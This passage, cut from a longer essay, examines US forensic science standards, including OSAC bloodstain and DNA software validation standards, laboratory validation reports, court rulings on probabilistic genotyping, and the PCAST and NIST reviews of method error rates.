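2. It tests the whole method, since testing the parts separately is not enough.
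3. The test material reflects the conditions of the case in question.
4. There are enough trials to support the level of performance that the laboratory claims.
5. If the results depend on who uses the method, the laboratory validates each practitioner's use of it.
6. If the results depend only on following a protocol, the laboratory tests whether the practitioner can follow it.
7. The practitioner can't know or guess the right answers, or how many of each there are.
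8. The laboratory sets the pass mark in advance, and the practitioner doesn't know it.

ANSI/ASB 072 comes close only to the first, and the critics say the exceptions that follow it cancel the requirement.

Suppose an examiner has to decide whether bloodstains on a shirt came from a moving knife or from brushing against a bloody surface. A weak standard might require only that the laboratory have a written procedure for validating this judgement. The laboratory could comply by writing that a senior examiner will look at some sample stains and confirm that the method is suitable. An auditor who found this document would have to pass the laboratory, even if nobody had tested the method on stains with a known cause.

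A testable requirement might say that each examiner must first classify 200 stains that a colleague has made in known ways on similar fabrics, without knowing how many there are of each kind. The laboratory would decide beforehand to reject the method for any examiner who got more than 5 percent wrong. An examiner who misclassified 30 of the 200 would fail with an error rate of 15 percent, although the same laboratory had passed under the weak standard. The numbers are invented, but an auditor could check each part of the requirement.

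The fourth requirement matters because a small test gives little information about how often a method fails. The critics compare 100 false positives in 1,000 trials with one in ten. Both rates are 10 percent, but only the larger test supports a claim that the true rate is about 10 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 12 percent for the larger test and from below 1 percent to about 45 percent for the smaller one.

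The critics' list also leaves some discretion. It sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum error rate, so a laboratory could set itself an easy pass mark. The list's main advantage over ANSI/ASB 072 is that the laboratory would still have to measure how often it was wrong, and a defense lawyer could use that figure in court.

Even a vacuous standard has some use, because a written procedure lets an outside expert see what a laboratory is supposed to do and whether it did it. The critics therefore go too far when they conclude that having no standard would be better. Their conclusion is stronger for validation, where a court may mistake the paperwork for a test result.

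### Does consensus make a standard sound?

In *Response to vacuous standards subversion of the OSAC standards development process*, Mohammed, McKiel and colleagues (2021) defended the way the Academy Standards Board works. They described how the board develops a standard from an OSAC draft and argued that the consensus process leads to "more robust, useful, and perhaps even more scientifically advanced standards".

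This argument has some merit, because mistakes that one group overlooks may be obvious to another. In the seized drugs dispute, outside comments eventually changed the wording.

The three critics and eight more scholars replied within months in *Reply to Response to Vacuous standards* (Morrison, Neumann and colleagues, 2021). They objected that Mohammed and colleagues had described the process without defending the content of the two standards. They argued that agreement is evidence of validity only when people reach it by applying valid scientific principles. If the two bloodstain standards are vacuous, a consensus process can produce vacuous standards.

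The reply makes the stronger argument. Finding out how often a method fails requires testing it on cases with known answers, which a committee's agreement that the method works can't replace. The 2009 committee had found that practitioners in some disciplines broadly agreed on their methods without knowing the error rates.

A detailed standard can also be inadequate. Morrison and colleagues describe a standard for identifying speakers by listening to recordings and comparing pictures of the sound. The Supreme Court indirectly cited it in *Daubert* as an example of a standard that controls a technique. It looked detailed, but they say its requirements were vague at the crucial steps. A federal court in Texas excluded the technique in 2003, and Morrison and colleagues know of no reported case since then where it survived a *Daubert* challenge.

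They were more cautious about the cause, saying they did not know whether the bloodstain standards were weak because the committees had broken the procedures, because the procedures were faulty, or for some other reason. They also said they supported OSAC and did not mean to attack it or the Academy Standards Board.

### What practitioners contribute

Practitioners know things that outsiders get wrong. When Kaye reviewed the seized drugs standard, he objected that "qualitative analysis" does not normally mean identification. The subcommittee replied that in chemistry it does, because a qualitative test shows which substance is present and a quantitative test shows how much. A committee of lawyers and statisticians might have replaced a standard term with one that chemists would misread.

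Practitioners also know what laboratories can manage. The subcommittee argued that one document could not cover sampling, validation, reporting and every technique for every drug without becoming useless to the analysts it was for. NIST's scientists wanted to require more specific techniques, and noted that about 90 percent of drug laboratories already used the main ones. A tougher rule might therefore have been feasible for most laboratories. Practitioners' knowledge of the burden a rule would impose is valuable, but they have an interest in overstating it, and outsiders may find it hard to tell when they are doing so.

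Probably the strongest argument for giving practitioners a large role is that laboratories are more likely to adopt the resulting standards, and nobody can force most laboratories to use an OSAC standard. The Illinois State Police told OSAC that it had already rewritten its policies statewide to match the 2017 drug standard. A standard that met all sixteen objectors' demands would have done less good if laboratories had ignored it. The argument is weaker where a law or an accreditor can require laboratories to follow standards they dislike.

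### Capture, habit or compromise?

Practitioner dominance is easy to show for OSAC's subcommittees, at least on paper. Capture is harder to show.

The seized drugs standard shows one sign of capture, because many laboratories already followed it when OSAC listed it. The listing changed little for them and made their existing practice official. But OSAC was new, so it also had a reason unrelated to capture for starting with a standard that laboratories already knew.

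The subcommittee's claim of "no uncertainty" more likely came from a shared habit of thought than from a wish to help prosecutors. Chemists who trusted their tests and rarely saw an identification proved wrong could write the claim without noticing the problem, and describe its correction as editorial. The subcommittee gave up the claim fairly readily and, according to Garcia and her colleagues, was removing it from other standards as well. A group that had included it to help prosecutors would probably have fought harder to keep it.

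The subcommittee was much less willing to give up the laboratories' discretion. It refused to specify quality checks, criteria for recognizing plants or the details of validation, all of which could have meant more work for laboratories. The written replies don't show whether it refused out of self-interest or because it honestly believed that laboratories differ too much for one rule.

There is even less evidence for the bloodstain standards. The published texts show that the requirements are weak, but not how they became weak. Earlier drafts and committee votes could show whether members removed demanding clauses or never considered including them.

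Compromise could also weaken standards, even on a committee without a practitioner majority. When a text needs the support of two thirds or 90 percent of a committee, the easiest way to win over opponents is often to delete what they object to. The Commission had no practitioner majority, and a minority of its members still blocked minimum requirements for the contents of forensic reports.

The two bloodstain standards can't show how common these problems are. Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan chose them because OSAC was asking for comments on them, and say they are not a representative sample of what either body produces. To find out whether practitioner control is associated with weaker requirements, someone would have to score a random sample of the Registry's standards against criteria like the critics' eight and compare committees with different memberships.

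The existing evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that practitioner control is more worrying in disciplines where practitioners have not measured their own errors. A committee can then mistake its members' confidence for evidence, and a few outside experts can point this out but can't block the standard. Practitioners did write strict rules for DNA, but that method already had a sound scientific basis, and a law gave laboratories a reason to comply.

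## What does compliance with a forensic standard show?

The critics of the two bloodstain standards argued from the texts alone that a laboratory could comply and still produce invalid results. Jin and colleagues studied ASB 018, which covers software for interpreting mixtures of DNA, and read both the standard and the reports that laboratories wrote when they tested a method. DNA analysis has a sound scientific basis, so any weakness in this standard can't be explained by weak science.

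### What the software calculates

Several people may leave DNA on the same gun, and a laboratory's instrument shows all of it at once. A person has at most two variants at each tested location in the DNA, and these appear as peaks on a chart. Six peaks at one location therefore suggest at least three people. Analysts often miscount the people because two of them can share a variant, a faint variant may not register, and the instrument produces false peaks.

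Probabilistic genotyping software deals with this uncertainty statistically. An analyst enters the DNA data and an estimate of the number of contributors. The software then compares two explanations, usually that the suspect and some unknown people left the DNA, or that unknown people alone left it. The result is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if the suspect did not

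A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed DNA than if the suspect did not, not that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed. Suppose the suspect was one of 10,000 people who were equally likely to have touched the gun. Before the DNA result, the odds against the suspect having touched it were 9,999 to 1. The result reduces them to about 10 to 1, so the probability that the suspect touched the gun is about 9 percent.

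The ratio also depends on who the unknown people might be. If the software assumes they are unrelated to the contributors, a contributor's brother can get a high ratio without having touched the gun. Defense lawyers raised this problem in a 2025 appeal (Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society*).

The two leading programs are STRmix and TrueAllele. In March 2025 the makers of STRmix reported that 91 US laboratories used it.

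### What ASB 018 requires

An OSAC subcommittee drafted ASB 018, the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020). It requires initial tests, which the developer may run, and then requires each laboratory to do its own study, called internal validation, before using the software on real cases.

The internal study has to "address" four properties. Accuracy means the software calculates correctly in cases simple enough to check another way. Sensitivity is its ability to support the presence of someone whose DNA is in the sample, and specificity is its ability to support the absence of someone whose DNA is not. Precision describes how much the ratio varies when an analyst reruns the same data.

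The laboratory must use samples of known composition that represent the casework it intends to do, including degraded samples. It must evaluate the settings analysts choose and "consider" what happens when analysts overestimate or underestimate the number of contributors. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader approves the documents that show compliance.

These requirements are more specific than those of the bloodstain validation standard.

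### Five compliant reports

Jin and colleagues took their reports from a public repository where laboratories voluntarily upload validation studies. It held five on probabilistic genotyping, all about STRmix. Two came from New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner (OCME), and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Maryland State Police and the Palm Beach County sheriff in Florida.

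The researchers first listed every "shall" requirement for a laboratory's internal study in ASB 018, and read unclear wording as permissively as possible. For example, the laboratory has to evaluate whether its samples suit the software's intended use, and the researchers accepted any claim in the report that the samples were suitable. They then compared the reports with the standard's aims, which they inferred from its text and an official factsheet. They did this for five stages of an audit: choosing what to test, setting expectations, testing, judging the results and reporting them.

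All five reports could be read as compliant. Jin and colleagues still found shortcomings at every stage, although not every report had every fault.

Maryland and Palm Beach gave the software the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. New York's analysts made their own estimates for a 2021 study and set the number too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Such underestimates caused several of the software's failures to support a true contributor. The New York office wrote that a trained analyst would notice when the software's output looked wrong, but it did not test whether analysts did.

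In Colorado, the developer may have done some or all of the work. The laboratory's quality director wrote in a memo at the front of the report that the developer had submitted the summary and data files.

The laboratories rarely said in advance what result would be acceptable. Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though a prosecutor or defense lawyer might have expected different rates.

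Maryland tested precision on a single four-person mixture, while New York's 2021 study used eight mixtures. For sensitivity and specificity, Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York tested 40. None of the laboratories discussed whether their samples were large enough. Even if the software had handled all 17 correctly, its true failure rate on such mixtures could be as high as about one in six, at 95 percent confidence. With 40 correct results, the upper limit would be about one in 14.

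No laboratory called an error unacceptable. In its earlier report, the New York office described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The office also plotted the ratios for people who had not contributed but left out the exact values, so an outside expert could see several false positives but could not check them.

This is strong evidence about what the standard permits, because one compliant but inadequate report is enough to show that compliance doesn't guarantee adequacy. It is much weaker evidence about how most laboratories behave. Jin and colleagues estimate that about 100 such reports exist, and the five they found came from laboratories that chose to share them. All five cover the same program, and the laboratories used a template from its developer. The researchers also didn't watch anyone work, and an accreditor might read the requirements more strictly than they did. Two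 of them, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software, so they know the reports well but are not neutral.

### Did the standard change anything?

Three of the five reports were older than ASB 018, and only Maryland's 2024 report claimed to comply with it. New York's 2021 study followed SWGDAM's guidelines instead (NYC OCME). Jin and colleagues infer that laboratories could comply without changing much.

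Two records published by the Texas Forensic Science Commission suggest that some laboratories could comply with ASB 018 without new testing. In an *OSAC Registry Compliance Form*, a laboratory's quality division stated that its existing validation and the developer's met every requirement of the standard. According to *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, the Texas state police laboratories reported only partial adoption from October 2023 to May 2025. The parts they had not adopted concerned documentation and its approval, so the standard did require some changes from them.

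The AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ASB 018* (2018) records a commenter's complaint that the 2018 draft still did not apply retroactively to laboratories that had already validated their software. The published text only advises those laboratories to review their validation and add to it where necessary.

### A limit that nobody has to set

One purpose of an internal study is to find out where the software stops being reliable. ASB 018's definition of such a study includes the "determination of limitations of the system". The AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018, 1st Ed., 2020* explains that these limitations establish the range of DNA profiles on which the program works effectively. But the factsheet carries a notice that it does not interpret the standard, and the standard never defines "limitations" or requires a laboratory to list them.

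Suppose a laboratory tests 40 five-person mixtures and the software wrongly excludes a true contributor in ten of them. By reporting this, it has addressed sensitivity. It can then write that the errors were not unexpected, advise analysts to be careful, and keep using the software for such mixtures. Colorado's laboratory did something similar when it found false negatives and told analysts to "exhibit caution".

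| Wording in ASB 018 | The least a laboratory can do |
|---|---|
| "shall address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Run some tests of each and describe the results, with no pass mark |
| "shall consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors | Change the number and note whether the ratio rises or falls |
| "shall perform sufficient studies" | Choose any number of samples without giving a reason |
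| "limitations" | Mention errors without ruling out any type of sample |

None of the four laboratories used the failures it observed to rule out types of sample. Some set a range of ratios, such as 0.001 to 1,000, that they would report as inconclusive. This protects a suspect from a false positive within that range, but not from one with a much higher ratio.

A laboratory may still have limits that its validation report doesn't mention. ASB 018 requires a laboratory to base its protocols for interpreting results on its internal study, and a strict auditor could look for limits in those protocols. San Diego's police laboratory, for example, has a rule in its technical manual against analysing DNA mixtures from six or more people, which a study of validation reports alone would miss.

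A tighter requirement could read:

> Before testing, the laboratory shall list the types of sample it intends to analyse, classified by number of contributors, amount of DNA, degradation and possible family relationship. For each type, it shall state how many samples it will test, which likelihood ratios it will count as errors, and the highest error rates it will accept. Its own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors without knowing the true number. The laboratory shall not report a likelihood ratio for any type that it did not test or for which its error rates exceeded those limits. It shall publish its results and the types it has ruled out.

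Under this wording, Maryland would have had to decide beforehand whether a false negative rate of 16 percent was tolerable. If it had set the limit at 10 percent, it could not have used the software on mixtures with a higher rate. A laboratory could still choose a high limit, but a defense lawyer could see the figure and question it.

The draft follows most of the advice in the study by Jin and colleagues. They want standards to name who must do each task, set a minimum for it, and require the steps that later ones depend on. They do not ask for a single national error rate. They also want defense lawyers and other outsiders to help write standards, because users prefer flexible wording that suits what they already do.

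Flexibility also has a practical purpose. In an annex to ASB 018, the AAFS Standards Board explains that laboratories' approaches and types of data will vary. A laboratory that tested four possible numbers of contributors, three amounts of DNA and three levels of degradation would have 36 types of sample. At 40 samples each, it would need 1,440 mixtures, before considering relatives. A small laboratory might not manage this, but it could accept a narrower range of casework and test only that range.

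SWGDAM may introduce stricter rules for DNA laboratories. Its draft *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module* proposes minimum requirements for the internal studies that laboratories must already do under the FBI's standards. Laboratories have more reason to follow the FBI's standards than ASB 018, because they can lose access to the national DNA database if they don't.

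### How judges use compliance

The government can present compliance with ASB 018 as a reason to admit evidence. In *United States v. Anderson*, police in Pennsylvania found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID. The state police laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun and could not say whether any of it was Anderson's. It sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele, and Cybergenetics calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

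In *United States v. Anderson* (Brann, 2023), the defendant asked the trial court to exclude the result. The government produced a document in which Cybergenetics explained, paragraph by paragraph, how its software complied with ASB 018. Judge Brann accepted the explanation and counted compliance in favor of admission. One clause of the standard requires a laboratory to check its settings on fresh data. On that clause, Brann was satisfied by the company's statement that "[s]ufficient testing is done on a variety of data sets", which Anderson had not refuted.

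Adams, who co-wrote the later study, testified for Anderson. The defense cited a passage in the annex about calibrating software with a laboratory's historical data, which TrueAllele's founder had said his program did not need. Brann replied that the annex was only supporting information, although ASB 018 labels it "normative", which normally means that it is part of a standard's requirements. But Brann also observed that the passage describes calibration without requiring it, which was enough to defeat the argument.

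The company that sold the software supplied the proof of compliance in *Anderson*. In *Gissantaner*, a 2021 case about STRmix on which Brann relied, an FBI audit had confirmed that the Michigan State Police laboratory followed SWGDAM's guidelines. An outside audit is better evidence that a laboratory followed the rules, but it can't make up for vague rules.

A federal appeals court upheld Brann's decision in March 2026 (Bove 2026, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*). Bove wrote that the software was "reliable enough" and that Anderson's lawyers could have raised their disagreements about ASB 018 in cross-examination at trial. But Anderson had pleaded guilty after failing to keep the evidence out, so no jury heard that cross-examination. Compliance was one of five factors, and all five favored the government, so the courts might well have admitted the evidence without it.

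Bove also wrote that a "positive" likelihood ratio supports the suspect's presence. Likelihood ratios are never negative, and only those above 1 support the suspect's presence. The error did not affect the result, but a judge who finds the basic statistic difficult is unlikely to notice that a validation study tested too few samples.

The limits of a laboratory's own validation have been more useful to defendants. In *Ortiz*, an analyst at the San Diego police laboratory decided that five people had left DNA on a gun found in a car, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Francisco Ortiz. The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors. Krane, testifying for the defense, pointed to several locations in the DNA profile with twelve peaks, which implied at least six people.

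The judge in *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz* excluded the result in June 2024 (Curiel, 2024). The sample was small and repeated testing had reduced it further, so some variants might not have been detected. Nobody had told the analyst that a mother and daughter, who would share variants, had also been in the car. In a study of 31 laboratories, analysts had misjudged the number of contributors in 64 percent of five-person mixtures and in every six-person mixture.

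The government argued that miscounting the contributors would make the software's results more conservative. Curiel answered that no study had tested this for six-person mixtures and that the laboratory refused to analyse them. The laboratory's written limit therefore gave the defense a specific rule to hold it to.

The laboratory did not base that limit on observed failures, however. Before 2016 it had stopped at four contributors because larger mixtures crashed its computer. It then raised the limit to five, even though its analyst had misjudged 45 percent of the five-person mixtures in the internal study supporting the change.

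Jin and colleagues report that the DNA sample in *Johnston*, a New York case from March 2025, exceeded the limits of the laboratory's validation. Hausman, Pollock and colleagues add in a defense summary, *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, that six biological relatives had used the comforter from which the DNA came, and that the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed. The judge also found the result irrelevant, since nobody disputed that Johnston's DNA was on his own comforter. The government appealed.

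### The 2023 change to Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony, and *Daubert* is the Supreme Court's interpretation of it. Since an amendment took effect on December 1, 2023, the rule now states that the side offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the conditions for admission. One condition is that the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case.

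The burden of proof was not new, but the committee that drafted the amendment believed many judges had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied the method properly, questions the judges should have settled first. For DNA software, the amended rule gives a judge more reason to ask whether the laboratory's validation covers samples like the one in the case, even if the program works well on simpler ones.

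The rulings on DNA software show little sign of this. Brann decided *Anderson* before the amendment took effect. Bove did not mention the amendment in 2026, although he required the government to show that the software was more likely than not reliable. He still left the dispute over compliance to cross-examination, which is close to the habit the committee wanted to stop.

Curiel asked the kind of question the amendment encourages, but did not mention the amendment either. Judges did not need the new wording to exclude such evidence. In *Williams*, a 2019 case that Curiel cited, a California court rejected results from a program called Bullet because the laboratory had validated the program for four contributors and the sample might have had five.

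## What happened when outside scientists tested the methods themselves?

Francisco Ortiz's lawyers could cite a limit the San Diego laboratory had set for its own software. A lawyer challenging a fingerprint or bullet match usually had nothing comparable, because few researchers had measured how often examiners were right. A standards committee can't determine a method's accuracy by voting. Its members negotiate over what laboratories should do, and many of them use the method themselves. In an independent scientific review, people with no stake in the method read the published tests and report how well it performed. Practitioners can submit evidence and criticize the findings, but they don't vote on them.

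The best-known review of forensic methods is *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the White House. The council wrote it after President Obama asked in 2015 what more scientists could do to ensure that forensic evidence was valid. Eric Lander, a geneticist who ran the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, led the six council members who prepared the report. None of the six was a forensic examiner, but they consulted examiners, prosecutors and scientists at the FBI and NIST. Harry Edwards, the judge who had co-chaired the 2009 committee, also co-chaired PCAST's panel of legal and statistical advisers.

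### What makes a method valid?

PCAST's central idea was foundational validity. A method has it when studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its intended use, and have measured its accuracy. An examiner who sees the same two prints again should reach the same conclusion, and so should other examiners. PCAST wrote that the rate of false positives, meaning declared matches between samples from different sources, should certainly be below 5 percent. Since an examiner can misuse a valid method, PCAST separately considered how to show that the examiner had applied it properly in a given case.

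Scientists can check an ordinary DNA test step by step, but not a fingerprint comparison, because its crucial steps are judgements in the examiner's head. PCAST therefore treated the examiner as a "black box". In a black-box study, many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the wrong answers.

PCAST accepted no substitute for such studies. Experience, accreditation, written protocols and agreement among practitioners can help people use a valid method well, but they can't show that it is valid. By this reasoning, even a well-written OSAC standard couldn't make a method valid.

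### Six errors in 3,628 comparisons

The FBI Laboratory ran the first large black-box study of fingerprint comparison and published it in 2011. The researchers gave each of 169 examiners 100 pairs of prints. To find pairs from different people that looked alike, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints and picked one of the closest wrong matches. The FBI knew how misleading a close match could be because in 2004 one of its examiners had wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon.

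The examiners reached a definite conclusion on 3,628 pairs from different people, and in six of them they declared a match:

false positive rate = 6 ÷ 3,628 = 0.17 percent, or about 1 in 604

Six errors is a small number, and other examiners might have made more by chance. PCAST therefore calculated an upper 95 percent bound of 1 in 306 on the error rate. If the true rate were that high, examiners would make about 12 errors on average in 3,628 comparisons, and six or fewer only 5 percent of the time. PCAST wanted jurors to hear the upper bound because the main danger is that they will underestimate the risk of a false match.

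A perfect score also leaves room for error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n comparisons right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero errors in 100 trials are therefore still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent. PCAST also cites a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases. Examiners would have to complete about 33 million comparisons without a mistake to support that figure.

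The Miami-Dade police ran a second suitable study and found a much higher rate, 42 false positives in 995 conclusive comparisons. That is 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors, but PCAST refused to remove them after the fact. Without them the estimate would have been 1 in 137.

The Justice Department told PCAST that verification by a second examiner makes the real risk much smaller, because the two examiners' error rates should be multiplied. Two examiners who each make one mistake in 24 comparisons would make the same mistake only once in 576. But this holds only if their mistakes are unrelated, and a confusing pair of prints may well mislead both. The direct evidence was encouraging but limited. In Miami, second examiners checked 15 of the 42 false positives and repeated none.

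PCAST's bounds have a similar weakness, because the formula treats every comparison as an independent trial with the same chance of error. In a black-box study of firearms examiners, five of the 218 participants made 20 of the 22 false matches. A single error rate describes such a group poorly, and the uncertainty is probably greater than the formula gives.

### A verdict for each method

| Method | PCAST's verdict in 2016 | Main evidence |
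|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Valid | Scientists had tested each step |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Valid only with software and within narrow limits | Adequate tests covered three people, with the minor contributor supplying at least 20 percent |
| Fingerprints | Valid, with a substantial false positive rate | Two suitable studies, with upper bounds of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 |
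| Firearms | Short of valid | One suitable study, with an upper bound of 1 in 46 |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | False positive rates typically above 10 percent |
| Shoeprints traced to one particular shoe | Not valid | No suitable studies |
| Hair under the microscope | Not shown to be valid | DNA tests contradicted 11 percent of the FBI's associations |

There were more firearms studies than the table suggests, but most had a serious flaw. Examiners received bullets or cartridge cases to match against known guns, and the right gun was always among them. They could score perfectly by picking the closest match each time, which they can't safely do in a real case. Across four such studies, examiners made two false matches in more than 10,000 answers. When researchers left out some of the right guns, the false positive rate was roughly 100 times higher.

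The one study that PCAST accepted came from the Ames Laboratory, a federal research laboratory with no connection to police work. Examiners in the study compared 2,178 pairs from different guns, wrongly matched 22 of them and called 735 inconclusive. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, since jurors normally hear only definite ones, and got a false-match rate of 1 in 66. Including them would lower the rate to 1 in 99.

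PCAST passed fingerprint comparison and failed firearms comparison, even though the firearms examiners had a lower error rate than the Miami fingerprint examiners. PCAST reasoned that more than one group must obtain a result before anyone relies on it. This rule is sound, but PCAST applied it leniently to fingerprints. No scientific journal had published the Miami study, and the upper bound on its error rate was 5.4 percent, above PCAST's 5 percent ceiling.

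PCAST also wanted scientists to have more power inside OSAC. It found that more than two thirds of OSAC's 600 members were forensic professionals and only 14 were statisticians. It proposed a Metrology Resource Committee of measurement scientists, statisticians and others from outside forensic science, which would publicly approve or reject every standard before it reached OSAC's board. OSAC has not adopted such a veto. The panel that has approved its drafts since 2025 reserves one of nine seats for a statistician.

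### The Justice Department refuses twice

PCAST advised the Attorney General to keep federal prosecutors from using methods that lacked adequate studies. Within days, Attorney General Loretta Lynch said in a statement that the department would not follow PCAST's advice on admitting forensic evidence and that the existing legal standards were sound. The Intercept quoted the statement in *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016).

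The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria, applied them inconsistently and overlooked "numerous published research studies" that met them. A spokesperson sent The Intercept a list of six studies. Lander replied that the council had already reviewed all six, and that only one reported a test of a method in current use.

PCAST then asked everyone concerned for studies it had missed. It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers and published its conclusions in an addendum two weeks before Obama left office. According to PCAST (2017), the Justice Department told the council in late December that it had no further studies to offer. The department's main factual objection was therefore unsupported, although the complaint about inconsistency had some merit.

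Several OSAC subcommittees also replied, and their letters show why a separate review was useful. The hair subcommittee acknowledged that nobody knew the error rate for comparing hairs under a microscope, but denied that this made the discipline "any less scientific". The firearms subcommittee defended the flawed study designs, saying that examiners often begin a real case by sorting sets of ammunition. The fingerprint subcommittee made a better point. It worried that a demand for more black-box studies would use up money needed to replace examiners' judgement with measurable criteria. PCAST agreed in part, saying that research on such criteria should take priority once a method's accuracy is known.

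The makers of the two leading DNA programs disagreed about whether each kind of mixture needed testing. John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, accepted that it did. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, argued that testing was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his software to implicate the wrong person. PCAST was not persuaded, because the calculation depends on assumptions about DNA data that could be wrong.

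Other critics attacked the council itself. A laboratory lobbying group pointed out that Lander sat on the board of the Innocence Project. That was a real conflict of interest, but its effect on the results is hard to see. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and PCAST found fingerprint comparison valid. The National District Attorneys Association accused the council of usurping the role of the courts, although PCAST had expressly left it to judges to decide whether to admit firearms evidence. The association later wrote to Obama to dispute the report's logic (National District Attorneys Association, 2016).

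On January 13, 2021, a week before President Trump left office, the Justice Department rejected the report again. In a press release, *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors*, it argued that comparing patterns does not belong to metrology, the science of measurement, because examiners compare features by eye and give their conclusions in words. This is true, but researchers can still count how many of those conclusions are wrong.

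The department also argued that there is more than one way to validate a method, and that PCAST was therefore wrong to insist on a fixed set of nine design criteria. This is a reasonable objection to treating every criterion as essential, but examiners still need to be tested on samples with known answers. None of the groups that wrote to PCAST in 2016 had identified another way to establish the validity of a subjective method.

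The department was right that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. In the Ames study, for example, five firearms examiners made most of the mistakes. But if examiners differ that much, a court has more reason to ask for the test results of the examiner who is testifying.

The statement was unsigned. Temple Law School's *"Trumpian" Forensics* (2021) described it as one of several last-minute moves to constrain the next administration. The Innocence Project (2021) protested to the acting Attorney General. In June, Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), filed on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the department to retract the statement. However, Lynch had already turned down PCAST's advice under the president who asked for it.

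### How judges used the report

PCAST's findings do not bind prosecutors or courts, as Amie Ely told state prosecutors in an article for the National Association of Attorneys General. She expected defense lawyers to use the PCAST report's arguments anyway, and they did. The first published opinion to mention the report was a concurrence in a District of Columbia appeals case, where the judge welcomed the report as a help to courts (see LLRX's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Casts Doubt* (2017)).

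The best evidence of the report's influence is that the Department of Justice, its main opponent, acknowledged in 2021 that several courts had cited it when they limited what firearms examiners could say about the source of a bullet or cartridge case. Such limits let the jury hear the evidence but stop the examiner from overstating it.

Other judges were unimpressed by the report. An index of rulings on the legal blog *Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law* (2016), with entries up to 2019, includes one in which a Washington state appeals court found the report "of dubious value" and another in which a federal court admitted firearms testimony despite it. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, now keeps a searchable database of such decisions, *Post-PCAST Court Decisions Assessing the Admissibility of Forensic Science Evidence*. The report gave judges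 a reason to restrict testimony, but those who preferred to follow earlier rulings could still do so.

### NIST takes over the reviewing

PCAST wanted NIST to evaluate forensic methods continuously and publish a report every year. The Commission had made a similar request but got no answer. NIST took up the work because Congress began funding it in 2018, the year after the Commission closed. NIST calls these evaluations scientific foundation reviews.

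The Commission had wanted such evaluations to determine which standards OSAC could put forward, but NIST's reviews don't have that power. A NIST team collects published studies and other data, describes the evidence for a method and identifies what nobody has tested (NIST). It then releases a draft for public comment. NIST's *Scientific Foundation Reviews* lists five subjects: DNA mixtures, digital evidence, bite marks, firearms and footwear.

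*DNA Mixture Interpretation*, by Butler, Iyer and colleagues, appeared as a draft in June 2021. Its main finding was that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods were (NIST). Jin and colleagues later ran into the same problem when they looked for laboratories' validation reports. The draft drew 63 sets of comments, totaling almost 450 pages. NIST published the final version in 2024, three and a half years after the draft, with newer studies and updated data.

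NIST's reviewers assessed the scientific basis of digital evidence techniques and recommended ways to improve them. New devices and applications constantly change the field, so any review will soon be out of date.

The bite mark review was the most critical. A dentist who links a bite to a suspect assumes that people's front teeth differ enough to identify them, that skin records the differences, and that an examiner can read them from the mark. In its October 2022 draft, NIST found that the data supported none of these assumptions, and the final version had only minor changes (NIST, 2023). By then the Texas commission had advised courts to stop admitting bite marks, and PCAST had advised against spending much money on trying to rescue the method.

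NIST has not published even a draft of the firearms review. Its team was presenting the work in public by 2022, but in late November 2026 NIST's page for *Firearm Examination* still listed the draft as forthcoming. NIST gives no reason for the delay. It may be waiting for better studies or finding the subject difficult, and nothing suggests that prosecutors have delayed the review.

### Influence without power

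The clearest effect of outside criticism has been more testing. The FBI ran its fingerprint study in response to the 2009 report. In November 2024, researchers from NIST and the research organization Noblis published a black-box study of bullet comparison that included damaged bullets, which earlier studies had not covered (NIST). A working group then recommended changes to laboratory procedures, quality checks and training (NIST, 2025). Practitioners have also supported some of this research. The International Association for Identification, in a paper opposing cuts to NIST's forensic work, called firearms analysis "a subjective science" that needs databases and statistical methods (IAI).

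Laboratories have been slower to change what they tell courts. PCAST wanted examiners to report the error rates found in suitable studies. But NIST writes that many forensic providers give only their opinion, with no information on how the method performed on samples like those in the case. The Justice Department's rules still let its fingerprint examiners leave out this information.

Bite mark analysis had been losing support for years, so it is hard to credit the reviews with its decline, including the end of OSAC's dental subcommittee. A review can more easily help end a method that prosecutors rarely need than one they use every week.

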